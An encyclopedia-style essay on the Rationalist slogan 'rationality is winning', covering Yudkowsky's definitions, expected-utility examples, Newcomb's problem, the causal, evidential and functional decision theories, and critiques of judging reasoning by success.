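# Rationality as winning, and the objection that it misdescribes action

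## What "rationality is winning" means

"Rationality is winning" is a slogan of the Rationalists, the community that grew up around the website LessWrong from 2009. It means that being rational is doing whatever systematically achieves one's goals. On this view, a way of thinking that keeps failing to achieve them is not rational, however sensible it looks. Critics object that success and good reasoning are different things, since people can reason carefully and still fail, or reason badly and get lucky. Some also argue that the slogan rests on a mistaken picture of action, in which a person first has a goal and then picks the best means to it.

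Most of the community's early ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote many posts about human reasoning and its errors for LessWrong and an older blog, Overcoming Bias. The edited collection of these posts, *Rationality: A-Z*, introduces the ideas behind LessWrong, the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning skills) and a good part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to LessWrong's page on *Rationality*, many members prefer to call themselves "aspiring rationalists" because they aim to be rational and don't want to boast that they already are. This use of "rationalist" is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz.

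### Two kinds of rationality

Rationally Speaking's blog post *Confusion over two kinds of rationality* (2012) points out that people use the word "irrational" in different ways: economists often call an act irrational when it goes against the agent's own interest, psychoanalysts seem to mean that it is emotional, and in ordinary talk "that's irrational" may mean little more than "I disagree". Rationalists use "rational" in two senses, which Yudkowsky defined in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* (2009).

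Epistemic rationality means systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs. Someone who looks around a room and concludes that a bookcase stands against the wall has made a kind of map, which is accurate if the bookcase is there. Probability theory supplies the standard for judging how likely a belief is to be true. By that standard, it is a mistake to think it more likely that Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz, because the first cannot be true unless the second is too.

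Instrumental rationality means systematically achieving one's values. Yudkowsky describes it as choosing actions that lead to outcomes higher in one's preferences, which he "sometimes call[s] 'winning'". The word sounds competitive, but he has explained more than once that he does not mean it that way. In the book version of the essay, *What Do I Mean By "Rationality"?*, he adds that a life's project can be collaboration or self-sacrifice, since a person's values cover everything they care about, including other people. In this sense, a father who gives up his career to nurse a sick child is winning if that is what he most wants to do.

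Accurate beliefs usually help people get things done, but Rationalists disagree about whether that is the only reason to care about them. When LessWrong reran the 2009 essay, one reader in the discussion put accuracy ahead of getting things done, and another later insisted that accuracy matters only because it is useful.

### Ends, means and expected utility

Philosophers wrote about instrumental rationality long before LessWrong existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone shows it "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". An end is what a person acts for, and a means is what the person does to bring it about. Philosophers use "bring about" broadly. A means can cause the end, as flicking a switch causes a room to light up. It can also be part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata, or merely meet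 a condition for it, as registering for a conference does for attending. A means need not be certain to work. The word "end" is ambiguous, because it can stand for an action (lighting the room) or a state of affairs (the room's being lit). Yudkowsky defines rationality in terms of outcomes, which are states of affairs.

Many ends are also means to further ends. A woman takes a bus to reach an interview, goes to the interview to get a job, and wants the job partly for the salary. Rationalists use "terminal goal" to mean an end that someone wants for its own sake. Hers might be her children's happiness, or the work itself.

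Since means are uncertain, a person needs some way to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The usual answer comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, which some philosophers regard as simply being the theory of instrumental rationality. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much she values it. She then multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, given the action, and adds up the results:

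expected utility = (probability₁ × utility₁) + (probability₂ × utility₂) + …

Suppose the interview is at nine and she can go by bus or by taxi. Arriving by bus is worth 100 to her if she is on time and 20 if she is late. The taxi fare takes 15 off each figure, so arriving by taxi is worth 85 on time and 5 late. The bus is on time on 70 per cent of mornings and the taxi on 95 per cent.

- Bus: 0.70 × 100 + 0.30 × 20 = 76
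- Taxi: 0.95 × 85 + 0.05 × 5 = 81

She should take the taxi. If money were tighter and the fare counted as 25 instead of 15, the taxi would come to 71 and she should take the bus, even though the traffic was the same. The calculation takes her values as given and finds the option that best serves them.

Yudkowsky uses expected utility as a standard for judging human choices, not as a method for making them. In the 2009 essay, he wrote that the full calculation is out of reach on most real problems, just as nobody can predict the stock market by computing the movements of quarks. He said this was why LessWrong needed to be a whole website rather than a single page of axioms. In his view, people have to learn their own biases, stop deceiving themselves and get into a fit emotional state to act.

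### How the slogan changed

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that "Rational agents should WIN". He was discussing Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which people who choose as most decision theorists recommend predictably end up poorer than people who do not. The orthodox view was that the poorer people had chosen rationally in a situation that rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky rejected this, writing that "Every rule is up for grabs, except the rule of winning." He called any favoured procedure of reasoning a "ritual of cognition" and argued that the only reason to stick to one is the belief that it wins.

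Yudkowsky is a Bayesian: he takes probability theory as the law of belief and expected utility as the law of choice. But he conceded that one cannot define rationality as winning and also define it as Bayesian theory. If Bayesian methods systematically led to lower rewards than some alternative, purely because of the decisions they produced, he would throw them out. For him, the link between rationality and the mathematics is therefore a discovery about what works. Only rewards that result from decisions count in this comparison. People may reasonably envy someone else's genes or cheerful temperament, he argued, but if they envy only the other person's choice, they should make that choice.

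By the following year Yudkowsky was thinking of dropping the phrase, because readers had taken it as a promise that anyone who declared himself a rationalist would get everything he wanted without effort. He had wanted to stop people from consoling themselves when they follow a procedure that respectable people approve of and keep losing. After each loss they tell themselves that they behaved reasonably, that the universe is unfair, and that those who got ahead must have cheated. An investor might do this for years while losing money on a textbook model. Yudkowsky answered that if the supposedly irrational competitor beats you "on a systematic and predictable basis", which takes more than one bad year, then it is time to reconsider what you think is rational.

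He proposed several replacements, and "Rationality is systematized winning" is the one that lasted. LessWrong's old wiki used it as a page title. Readers kept objecting. Some pointed out that winning is an outcome, not an action, so an agent can only try to win. They said "Rationalists maximise expected utility" would cause less trouble. The reply was that people would then defend their ruined plans by saying how good the expected performance had been. Another reader suggested a weaker rule, that whatever systematically loses is not rationality.

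In *Rationality: Appreciating Cognitive Algorithms* (October 2012), Yudkowsky tried a more exact definition. He observed that the word "rational" usually adds nothing to a sentence. "It's rational to believe the sky is blue" conveys no more than "the sky is blue". The word is useful only when the sentence is about ways of thinking in general, as in the claim that chasing sunk costs (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it) is irrational. He concluded that the word properly applies to cognitive algorithms, or mental procedures, that systematically promote accurate beliefs or the achievement of goals.

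Two days later, in *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational*, Yudkowsky argued that, in practice, a comparison of the evidence for four diets is about *optimal* dieting, whereas an article on how sunk costs lead people to eat food they are not hungry for is about *rational* dieting. He also feared that a community that calls its preferred diets and political parties "rational" could come to behave like the novelist Ayn Rand in a story he retold. She decided that a friend could never be a real soulmate because he enjoyed the music of Richard Strauss.

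Much of this is about thinking more than doing. A LessWrong post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one of his "huge" mistakes was writing too much about rational belief and too little about rational action.

He returned to the slogan on 26 December 2023, writing that with more thought he would have chosen drier words from the start. He now described a person's present success as a "sanity check" on how rational that person can claim, at most, to have been. He added that anyone who says the winning strategy is not the most rational one should check the meaning of their words as well as their reasoning. This is much more modest than the 2008 slogan. Poor results limit how rational a person can claim to be, but good results may be luck and establish nothing by themselves. The bolder attitude has survived, though. In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Clifton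 and DiGiovanni still found a pervasive feeling in the community that one should choose norms of rationality by picking the ones that win.

### Actual success, expected success and successful methods

The slogan "rationality is winning" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument about it comes from people switching between them.

Hardly anyone believes the literal reading of "rationality is winning", on which the rational act is whichever one turns out best. On that reading, if the taxi gets stuck behind an accident and the bus gets through, the woman with the interview should have taken the bus, and whoever bought the winning lottery ticket made a rational purchase. Yudkowsky's definitions exclude this reading by including the word "systematically". It also wouldn't help the woman choose, since at eight o'clock she does not know where the accident will be.

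One can instead judge her by expected success, meaning how the options looked when she chose. By that standard, the taxi was the rational choice even though it made her late. A common philosophical example shows a sharper difference between the two standards. Someone who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that she thinks is gin but is actually petrol. Given her belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her action fits her aims perfectly well, even though it will not get her a gin and tonic.

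Maximizing expected success can require a person to choose a probable loss. A bet that costs £1 and pays out £20 one time in ten has an expected return of £2, so it is worth taking for someone who can spare the pound, even though they will lose it nine times in ten. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such choices but warns against using the theory as an excuse after a loss or as a reason to stop trying to make losing less likely. Yudkowsky would surely endorse that warning.

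Judging choices by expected value is a problem when the expectations are bad. Imagine that the woman gets the job and faces the same choice every morning, with the same values at stake, but has convinced herself that the bus is on time 95 per cent of the time. By her figures the bus is worth 96 and the taxi 81. She takes the bus every day, arrives late three mornings in ten, and averages 76 when she could have had 81. By her own estimates, she has maximised expected utility every time, which is the consolation Yudkowsky was attacking. A more extreme case is a man who convinces himself that his lottery ticket is certain to win. This greatly raises his expected winnings but makes him no richer.

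The commuter's mistake lies in how she arrived at the 95 per cent. If she recorded when the bus came and based her estimates on that record, she would do better over the year, and this would be the more rational method even on mornings when the bus was on time. On this third reading, rationality is a property of methods that succeed systematically, which is what the 2012 definition amounts to. This reading allows for luck and rules out the excuse. It is also incomplete, because a method succeeds or fails over some range of situations, for some length of time, and compared with some alternatives, and Yudkowsky's short definitions do not specify any of these.

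His considered view seems to combine all three. Rationality is a property of methods, expected utility describes what a perfect method would aim at, and actual results are evidence of how good one's method is. Arriving late a hundred times is much stronger evidence of a bad method than arriving late once. If this is right, the familiar complaint that a rational person can still lose is true but is not an objection to his view.

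### The picture of action behind the slogan

A different complaint does reach him, because even the reading about methods needs some account of what the methods are for. In the bus example a person has certain outcomes in view, ranks them, and chooses whatever best promotes them. This is the goal-based account of action, and it takes four things for granted:

1. The agent has a settled end before she acts.
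2. The end is an outcome, and she can value it apart from how she reaches it.
3. She can rank the possible outcomes and choose the best.
4. The way to judge her rationality is to look at her choices one at a time.

The list is an analysis of what the definitions and the calculation presuppose. It is not the Rationalists' own wording, and some of them would reject parts of it.

The 2008 essay shows most clearly that the end comes first. Some philosophers had argued that people must limit how much they value very long lives, or else they will accept bets that are sure to lose. Yudkowsky replied that what he wants is not open to revision on such grounds: "Toss out the losing ritual; don't change the definition of winning." It is plausible that the end comes first for the woman on her way to an interview, since she knew what she wanted before she left the house. But someone who takes up painting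 may not know what she wants from it until she has painted for some years. A Rationalist could say that she had the goal all along and was slow to find it, but it is unclear whether that describes her or just saves the theory.

The bus and the taxi also differ only in when they arrive and what they cost, so it is easy to treat the journey as a means to a result. Playing a sonata is harder to treat this way, because the pianist does not play the measures in order to have played them. Rationalists can reply that utility can attach to anything, including how something comes about, so "having played it well, with attention" is an outcome like any other. This reply works, but the more of the activity one includes in the outcome, the less it means to say that rational people choose their actions for the sake of outcomes.

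The phrase "outcomes ranked higher in your preferences" assumes a ranking, and the arithmetic depends on the 100 and the 20. People want money, health, learning, company and enough sleep, all out of the same twenty-four hours. Yudkowsky's admission that nobody can do the full calculation does not fully answer this difficulty, because it concerns computing power and still assumes that a ranking exists. A person who wants to write a good book may have no ranking of the books she might write, and more time to calculate would not give her one.

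Judging choices one at a time is more typical of textbook decision theory than of Yudkowsky. A LessWrong primer, *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), describes decision theory as the study of making "optimal" or "rational" choices. The taxi calculation evaluates one such choice on one morning, whereas Yudkowsky's 2012 definition applies to the procedure behind the choice. He had already asked in 2008 what general disposition would serve someone who expects to meet problems like Newcomb's but doesn't know their exact form. He noted that even his opponents would, if they could, bind themselves in advance to the choice they call irrational.

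## Success as a test of decisions: Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the thought experiment behind Yudkowsky's slogan, is a game that the philosopher Robert Nozick first described in print in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about whether the players who predictably leave richer are more rational.

A player enters a room with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she came in, a predictor studied her and guessed what she would do. If he expected her to take only the opaque box, he put the million in it. If he expected her to take both, he left it empty. He can no longer change what is in the boxes. He has been right about 99 per cent of earlier players, whichever choice they made. The player knows all this, cares only about the money and will play once.

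| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Someone who takes one box has a 99 per cent chance of finding the million, and someone who takes both has a 1 per cent chance. On average they can expect:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

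The objection to this argument is that the money is already in place when the player chooses. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. Let p be the probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The player can see that taking both is worth $1,000 more without knowing p.

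Each calculation belongs to a general theory of choice. Soares and Levinstein (2017) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that an evidential decision theorist does whatever would be the best indication of a good outcome, and a causal decision theorist does whatever tends to cause one. Both multiply utilities by probabilities, as in the choice between the bus and the taxi. The evidential theorist uses the probability of each outcome given that she performs the act, while the causal theorist uses the probability that the outcome would come about if she performed it. For the woman going to her interview, the two probabilities are the same because the traffic does not depend on anyone's guess about how she will travel.

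The theories conflict even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right with probability R, the evidential theorist takes one box whenever R × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. As Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, this is true for any R above 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right 60 per cent of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

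### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. People who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and people who take both leave with $11,000.
2. The player knows this before she chooses.
3. All these people face the same choice and want the same thing.
4. If people who choose one way predictably end up poorer than others who face the same choice, their way of choosing is irrational.
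5. So it is irrational to take both boxes.

The rules of the game determine the average winnings and imply that the player knows these averages, so a two-boxer can't blame bad luck for winning less. A two-boxer therefore has to deny either that the players face the same choice or that predictably ending up poorer is a sign of irrationality.

The best-known reply comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who would have taken both boxes. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), he answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts, so the irrational choice does not earn it.

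Lewis did not think this reply should convert anyone. He looked for a game that would force one-boxers to admit that they too could expect irrationality to pay better. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million for people he expects to choose irrationally *by the evidential theorist's own standard*. If the irrational choice is to take one box, then anyone who takes one box can expect the million, which makes taking one box rational by that standard. The same thing happens if the irrational choice is to take both, so the game is contradictory and can't be played. Lewis called the result a standoff. An evidential theorist who is making up her mind can never expect the option she thinks irrational to pay better, so she can go on treating riches as a sign of reason. A causal theorist can expect the irrational option to pay better and consistently say that this proves nothing.

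Yudkowsky argued against two-boxing by asking what two-boxers envy. His 2008 essay, on the website Read the Sequences, quotes a story by the philosopher James Joyce in which the $1 million, if there is one, is already in the player's bank account. Rachel accepts a further $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Irene is rich, and Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse. Joyce argues that Rachel envies Irene's options, an account with $1 million in it, rather than Irene's choice. Yudkowsky applied his rule that anyone who envies only another person's choice should make that choice. He argued that the predictor pays people for the choice they are expected to make, however they arrive at it, so Rachel only has to refuse the $1,000.

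He also described a version with higher stakes, in which your daughter has a disease that is 90 per cent fatal, the transparent box holds a serum with a 20 per cent chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95 per cent chance. Many people who would take both boxes for money might hesitate here. The case is a good test of whether they believe their own argument, but it doesn't change that argument, because the better serum is still either in the box or not.

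Yudkowsky is right that Rachel could have refused the $1,000, as Irene did, but it is much less clear that refusing would have made her rich. Her account was almost certainly empty when she chose, and if she had refused she would have gone home with nothing. To be rich, she needed to have been, some days earlier, someone the predictor expected to refuse. Causal theorists agree that becoming such a person in time would have been worth a great deal, but they deny that this gave her a reason to refuse the money once the prediction had been made.

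### Which players it is fair to compare

People's winnings are good evidence of how well they chose only if they started from the same position. An angler who throws back every tenth fish from a well-stocked lake will take home more than one who keeps everything she catches in a nearly empty pond, but that doesn't show that throwing fish back is a good idea. A fair comparison holds all circumstances fixed except those the anglers' own choices affected.

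In Newcomb's problem, the dispute is over what "making a difference" means. If it means causing, the players did not start from equal positions, because nearly all the one-boxers had a million in the opaque box and nearly all the two-boxers did not. The comparison is fair if it means being evidence for something, since the contents of the opaque box then count as part of what the choice made a difference to. But these two readings simply restate causal and evidential decision theory. The argument from riches therefore refutes causal decision theory only for someone who has already rejected it, and on these terms it leaves the dispute unresolved.

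Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Even Erica rejects some comparisons of winnings. In an earlier game with transparent boxes, Erica's left-hand box was empty, while a player called Fred saw $1 million in his and took only that box, leaving $1,000 behind. Fred ended up richer than Erica, yet both women think he made a mistake. Erica explains that she and Fred had different evidence and so were not making the same choice. Chloe thinks the comparison between herself and Erica is also unfair, because Erica had more money in front of her.

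Chloe doesn't want to say that rationality has nothing to do with getting rich. She first imagines both players facing the same long series of full and empty boxes, where the two-boxer always comes out $1,000 ahead per game. A game with two doors raises a problem for this comparison. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time leaves $100 behind whichever door he expects the player not to open. If the player always opens the black door, she can expect $20 a game, but the white door would have paid an average of $80 in the same series. If she always opens the white door, the reverse is true. The comparison therefore makes both choices irrational, although she has to open one door.

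Chloe ends up with a different measure, which Gallow defends. On this measure, people show their rationality by the wealth their choices create, as opposed to the wealth they end up holding. The wealth a person creates is what her option earns over the long series of games that someone who chooses this way can expect to face, minus what the other option would have earned in the same series. With a 99 per cent predictor, a two-boxer can expect an average of $11,000 to be available, and she takes all of it. A one-boxer can expect $991,000 and takes all but $1,000. The one-boxer is richer in the way that an heir can be richer than a much better investor. In the door game either choice wastes $60, so either is permissible.

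This gives causal theorists a principled way to connect rationality with riches, but it has a drawback, which Gallow's envelope game shows. Envelope Y always holds $20. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time puts $100 in envelope X if he expects the player to take Y, and leaves X empty if he expects her to take X. People who take X average $10 when Y would have given them $20, so they waste $10 on average. People who take Y get $20 when X would have averaged $90, so they waste $70 on average. By Gallow's measure, the player should therefore take X. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can at least say that she got all the money available. Here, Chloe turns down a certain $20 for an average of $10 because taking the $20 would have been more wasteful. Erica thinks this is silly, and many readers will agree with her.

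### Testing theories instead of acts

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the two sides are in effect running different experiments. He wants decision theorists to work like researchers testing a drug, who change one thing, hold everything else fixed and observe the result. His model is the economist Thomas Schelling. In one game Schelling studied, two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. According to standard game theory, they can do no better than pick at random, which works half the time. Real people mostly say "heads" and do much better. Schelling considered a rule that works this well rational, whatever its justification.

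In Newcomb's problem, a researcher could vary the act and hold fixed everything the act does not cause, including what is in the opaque box. Taking both boxes would then yield $1,000 more. She could instead vary the theory by which people decide. The predictor would then adjust his predictions, and people who follow a theory that favours taking one box would usually get the million. Greene prefers to test theories. He accepts that ignorance, weakness and bad luck can keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to add rationality to the list. He thinks that when those other things are equal, the people who do best should be the most rational ones.

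Tested like this, evidential decision theory does badly in other games. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist who sees a million in one of them will take both, for the same reason that Erica thinks Fred was wrong. The predictor expects this, so she rarely sees a million. She also does badly in the "smoking lesion" problem. In this imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Without the lesion the figure is 1 per cent. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the usual reading an evidential theorist refuses to smoke, because smoking would be bad news about whether she has the lesion. She gives up a pleasure and is no safer. (Some defenders of the theory reply that she could tell from her own cravings whether she has the lesion, in which case smoking would tell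 her nothing new.)

Greene wants a theory whose followers take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion case, but he found none that was entirely satisfactory. The philosopher Edward McClennen, for instance, proposed that people should stick to plans they made earlier. This doesn't help a player who first hears of the game after the predictor has made the prediction.

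For his test, Greene assumes that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and he excludes games that reward or punish people merely for holding a certain theory. If a demon killed causal decision theorists, their deaths would not be evidence against their theory, just as a flu drug isn't useless because someone poisons every patient who takes it. Greene also accepts an awkward limit on the test. If the predictor made his prediction before the player was born, her theory cannot have influenced him, so an experiment on such cases measures the success of whatever produced her.

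Which theory does better depends on how the predictor gets his information. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policymaker who can teach a whole population to follow one theory. Teaching people causal decision theory gains each of them the $1,000 in the transparent box, but it may also make the predictor more likely to leave the other box empty. It pays overall only if it raises that likelihood by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because $1,000 is a tenth of a per cent of the $1,000,000 that the other box might hold. If the predictor goes by age and sex, the teaching doesn't affect his predictions, and causal theorists do better. If he watches people's eye movements or brain activity, he will probably notice the change, and evidential theorists do better. We can't tell which kind of predictor he is from a record of 99 per cent correct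 predictions.

This improves on counting who is rich, but it addresses only what a policymaker should teach. Causal theorists can agree that she should teach people to take one box, because her lessons come before the prediction and can cause the million to be there. They will still say that a pupil facing the boxes should take both.

Neal also makes the answer depend on how the prediction works, though he does not judge theories by their results. He describes predictors who could exist today, using statistics about groups, such as how often people with a certain education and blood pressure take one box. Some apparent examples are not Newcomb problems. If a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked only about her degree, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty, so even an evidential theorist would take both. In realistic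 cases where she cannot work this out, Neal thinks common sense still favours taking both boxes.

Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could succeed only by simulating the player's thoughts in detail, and that on some views of the mind the simulation would be conscious. The player then could not tell whether she was the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put the million in. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either, and cares about what the real player wins. Taking one box then gains $1,000,000 with probability one half and costs $1,000 with probability one half, so even a causal theorist should do it. If Neal is right, some of the appeal of taking one box may come from imagining a predictor who could not work by ordinary means. But against an ordinary predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers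 still win more on average, and Erica can still ask her question.

### A theory built to win

In 2008 Yudkowsky said he had worked out a theory that recommends taking one box without giving wrong answers to other problems, but that explaining it would take a small book. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a later version. A functional decision theorist sees her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an action. She asks which output of that function would lead to the best result.

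Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a good predictor has worked through a model of the player's reasoning, and his result matches hers unless he makes a mistake. When she imagines taking both boxes, she therefore imagines a world in which he predicted this and left the opaque box empty, so she takes one box. A lesion, however, does not model anyone's reasoning, so when she imagines smoking, she imagines her chance of cancer unchanged, and she smokes. She gets the better result in both problems, while causal and evidential theorists each do badly in one.

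The same reasoning applies when two people think exactly alike. A woman and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. A causal decision theorist refuses to cooperate, because refusing gains her $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. Two functional decision theorists both cooperate and leave with $1,000,000 each.

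The most troubling case for causal decision theory may be one in which Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He is a perfect predictor and has already written down the city where he will look for her. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost her the equivalent of $1,000. If she expects to stay, causal reasoning favours fleeing, and if she expects to flee, it favours staying. On Joyce's account she settles on a 50.05 per cent chance of staying, so almost half the time she loses the $1,000 and still dies, in Aleppo. For $1, she could buy a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict, and letting it decide would give her a real 50 per cent chance of living. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that she will turn it down, because she treats Death's location as independent of her own choice and so believes she already has an even chance.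 Greene suggests that she could accept the coin as a way to break the tie once she can't decide between the cities, since it is better than any method Death can foresee.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where people have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how they behave in that problem. They have not managed to define fairness exactly. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular functional decision theorist, whom they call Fiona. Fiona always loses this game, though other people may win it. The game looks fair by the definition because its rules refer only to actions, yet it is plainly rigged against her.

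Their theory's strangest advice is about blackmail. A blackmailer can publish a secret that will cost Fiona $1,000,000 unless she pays him $1,000, and he sends a threatening letter only if he predicts that she will pay. Fiona's policy is to refuse, even after she receives the letter. Suppose he wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time. A person who always refuses then loses $900 on average, while a person who always pays gets a letter every time and loses $1,000. Fiona chooses between these policies by their average losses, so she refuses even on the rare occasion when doing so costs her $1,000,000. If the blackmailer's error rate rose above one in a thousand, she would pay.

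Schwarz, a philosopher, calls this advice insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which explains why he did not recommend an earlier version of the paper for publication as it stood. In his example, paying $1 would save the victim from ruin, and she is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to her again, so of course she should pay. People who are known to refuse get fewer threats, but that is an advantage of being that sort of person, and she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Among people who have received the letter, the ones who pay do far better. The same is true with two transparent boxes, where someone does better by taking both whether she sees the million or sees that it is missing.

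The strongest objection to judging a choice by how well people disposed to make it tend to do is that a disposition can help a person by changing which situations she gets into, without being any use in the situation she is in now. Schwarz accepts that selfish functional decision theorists often end up better off on average than selfish causal ones. He thinks a better test would give both the same wide range of problems, however those problems came about, and that the causal theorists would usually win. But he admits he can't prove that this is the right test. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that how a problem came about is often the most important fact about it, since Fiona receives so few letters because she would refuse to pay.

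Another of Schwarz's examples is harder for them to answer in this way. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory implied that they should not have children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have children. A causal theorist in his position has none and is happier. The man's own disposition cannot have influenced his father, so he cannot justify his misery by arguing that the disposition behind it benefits him overall.

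The theory is also incomplete. Fiona has to ask what would happen if her decision function gave a different output from the one it actually gives. But a mathematical function cannot give a different output for the same input, just as 6288 + 1048 cannot equal 7337. Her supposition is therefore mathematically false, and in ordinary logic such a falsehood implies anything, including that the opaque box holds a million whatever she does. Soares and Levinstein accept that a full statement of the theory needs an account of such suppositions, and they leave it to future work. In the standard examples it is fairly obvious what Fiona should imagine, but a theory recommended for its success in general needs a rule for the cases where it isn't.

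Schwarz thinks there is an easier way to get most of the same benefits, which is to build an agent with the right desires. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will leave him alone, although he is an ordinary causal decision theorist. Twins who care about each other as much as about themselves will cooperate. This approach is the opposite of Yudkowsky's rule that people should throw out a losing method and leave the definition of winning alone. It would not help in Newcomb's problem, where the agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

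## Whether winning can tell us how to reason

A simpler complaint about the slogan, which doesn't rely on Newcomb's problem, is that success is different from good reasoning. A chess player who agrees to start without one of her knights may play better than her opponent throughout the game and still lose.

Suppose a million people on a poor island each buy a $1 lottery ticket, and one of them wins $500,000. A visitor who wants to know how people get rich there will find that the only rich man bought a ticket. But the ticket buyers lost an average of 50 cents each, so the visitor would learn more from looking at all of them than from looking at the winner.

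Many choices come up only once, with no other players' results to average, so a person has to go by expected success. That is only as good as the expectations, as the commuter who overrated her bus found out. Keeping a record would help her, but she would still have to decide which part of it to use. Say the bus was on time on 70 of the last 100 mornings: 8 of the 20 wet ones and 62 of the 80 dry ones. Based on the whole record, the bus is worth 76 to her and the taxi 81. Based on the dry mornings alone, the bus is worth 0.775 × 100 + 0.225 × 20 = 82, so she should take it on dry mornings if the taxi is equally reliable in any weather.

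Sorting the mornings by weather seems sensible because rain slows traffic. She could also sort them by the colour of her coat, and in such a short record some colour would probably look lucky. She would ignore that because coats don't affect buses, but she already believed this and didn't learn it from her tally of late buses.

### Four meanings of winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni turn this kind of difficulty into a general argument against choosing norms of reasoning by whether they win. They consider four possible meanings of "winning" and argue that none gives much guidance without further assumptions.

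Winning could mean never following a dominated strategy, a plan that is certain to leave you worse off than another you could have followed. A man who thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day is also 60 per cent likely will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. He spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they use it to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. If he lowers his estimate for a dry day to 40 per cent, he avoids the certain loss. But he would also avoid it if he were in the Sahara and put rain at 99 per cent and a dry day at 1 per cent, because his beliefs would be consistent with each other even though they were inaccurate.

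He doesn't even need exact probabilities. He could hold only that the chance of rain lies within a range, rule out any plan that another plan beats at every probability in that range, and choose among the rest on other grounds, such as caution. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that people who reason like this can avoid sure losses too. But, as came out in the discussion under their essay, someone who works out a new plan at every step can avoid them only if he also excludes plans that would have looked dominated from where he started.

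One commenter protested that nobody thinks avoiding dominated strategies settles everything. That may be so, but people do use the argument to recommend Bayesian methods in particular, even though it leaves plenty of room for people who reason in other ways.

Perhaps winning means doing well in the long run. A gambler in front of a row of slot machines can try them all and keep going back to the ones that have paid best. If she plays long enough and keeps experimenting a little, her average winnings will approach those of the best machine. Mathematical results of this kind exist for many methods of learning, but they assume that she sees what each pull pays and can always pull again. Clifton and DiGiovanni mostly have in mind decisions about humanity's distant future, where neither assumption holds, but the problem is also common in ordinary life. Someone deciding whether to emigrate won't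 get a thousand tries and may never find out how staying would have gone. And if one of the machines takes everything the gambler owns on the first pull, a method that works given infinitely many pulls doesn't help her.

A third possibility is to rely on whatever has worked so far. Going with your gut may have worked well for judging people and still be a bad way to pick shares. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it succeed is still at work, which is why the commuter ignores her coat. Her belief about what is at work also needs support. If she says that her beliefs of this kind have usually been right, we can ask why that should continue. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the justification has to end in principles she accepts for some reason other than their track record.

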